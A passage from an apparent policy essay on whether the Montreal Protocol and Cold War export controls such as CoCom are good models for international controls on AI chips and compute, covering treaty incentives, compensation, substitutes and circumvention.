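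The ozone treaty's trade limits worked as an incentive because any country could regain access by joining. China has no such option under current American controls, since no Chinese AI law, however strict, would entitle its companies to Nvidia's best chips. The controls are meant to deny access, and their main effect on China's incentives may be to encourage it to build its own industry. Sastry and colleagues warn that the controls create a reason to develop a chip supply chain without American inputs. As that supply chain improves, the threat of being cut off from chips made with American inputs weakens.

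A country could also join, collect the benefits and leave. *If Anyone Builds It* treats chips sold to such a country as a smaller risk than chipmaking machines, because chips wear out while the machines could supply new ones for many years. Its draft treaty therefore presumes approval for chip sales between members but not for sales of manufacturing equipment. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that when countries act separately, circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between their rules.

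#### Paying for participation

The Multilateral Fund helped developing countries pay for other chemicals, and once their factories had switched they no longer needed CFCs. Proposals for AI would instead give countries a share of the benefits, such as joint research laboratories or access to advanced systems. Giving them chips would increase the stock the treaty was meant to control. Access to monitored chips in another country would be safer, but the recipient would depend on a foreign government to keep them running.

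The countries that need compensation may not be the poorest ones. Malaysia and its neighbours earn money from data centres that serve Chinese customers, and could ask to be paid for giving up that business. China accepted money to close its CFC plants early, but probably no fund could pay it enough to give up advanced AI. Giving poorer countries extra time to comply, as the Protocol did, would also be riskier for compute than it was for CFCs, because developers everywhere could rent chips in the exempt countries.

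### A model, or an unusually easy case?

People who see the Montreal Protocol as a model emphasise that it controlled a physical input made by few companies. Baxter argues for a similar treaty on compute, with a verifiable ceiling on the size of training runs so that no country can race ahead while others hold back. Scher cites the Protocol and arms-control treaties only to show that regulating AI internationally would not be unprecedented, and says this does not mean it would be easy.

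Critics think the Protocol's success is weak evidence about harder problems. In a discussion under a post by Dlal, one commenter called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because a few plants made the chemicals and substitutes were readily available. Another replied that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of frontier laboratories in one country. This omits Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, but the argument from concentration is stronger for chip factories than for laboratories.

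The critics are right that CFCs mattered much less to the companies that made them than AI chips do to Nvidia. According to *What does it take to ban a thing?*, CFCs accounted for 3% of DuPont's sales. DuPont opposed a ban until it had developed alternatives in 1986, and European governments resisted until their own companies had substitutes. Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion, which exaggerates the difference by comparing the size of a market with the value of a company. But Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China alone reached $2.4 billion in one quarter, a pace of nearly $10 billion a year, before Nvidia gave them up.

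The problem looked harder beforehand, and Jehn reports that many economists had thought such a problem could not be solved internationally. Regulation also helped to create the substitutes. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans in 1978 encouraged companies to look for alternatives. Other substitutes came after the treaty, including a prototype refrigerator without CFCs that engineers working with the campaign group Greenpeace built in only months in 1992. Governments therefore did not need to wait for every substitute before acting.

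For compute, however, substitutes may defeat the purpose of the controls. CFC substitutes kept food cold with much less damage to the ozone layer, but a better algorithm or a Chinese chip provides the same AI capability, with the same dangers, without the controlled input. High CFC prices therefore encouraged a solution, whereas high chip prices may encourage developers to get around the limit. No source makes this argument in these terms, but it seems the strongest reason to doubt the analogy. The argument does not apply if the aim is to save energy, and it would be weaker if narrow AI systems could provide most of the benefits of general ones. Some commenters on the essay about bans suggest that they could, although others doubt that anyone could draw a clear line between the two.

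*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the Protocol benefited from clear scientific agreement about the danger. The ozone hole gave governments a measurement they could all check, and AI has no equivalent yet. Scher argues that governments should still have a common interest, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill the people who built it as well as their rivals. This would make AI more like ozone, but only for governments that accept the premise. No country's military power depended on CFCs, while many governments expect AI to strengthen theirs.

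#### Uranium and the Cold War

Uranium enrichment is a better comparison for the durability of chips. Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge that enriches uranium, not to the ore, because the chip processes data without being consumed. Nuclear inspectors already monitor enrichment plants, much as inspectors might monitor data centres. But chips are harder to detect at a port because they are not radioactive. Anyone who downloads a trained model also avoids the compute needed to train it, whereas someone who reads a published nuclear weapon design still needs enriched uranium.

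The closest precedent for controls meant to hold back a rival is CoCom, the group through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that CoCom's control lists kept growing, banned goods leaked through other countries and the allies quarrelled over enforcement. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Soviet Union obtained many restricted technologies anyway, but its economy was poor at using them, while Chinese companies are much better at it.
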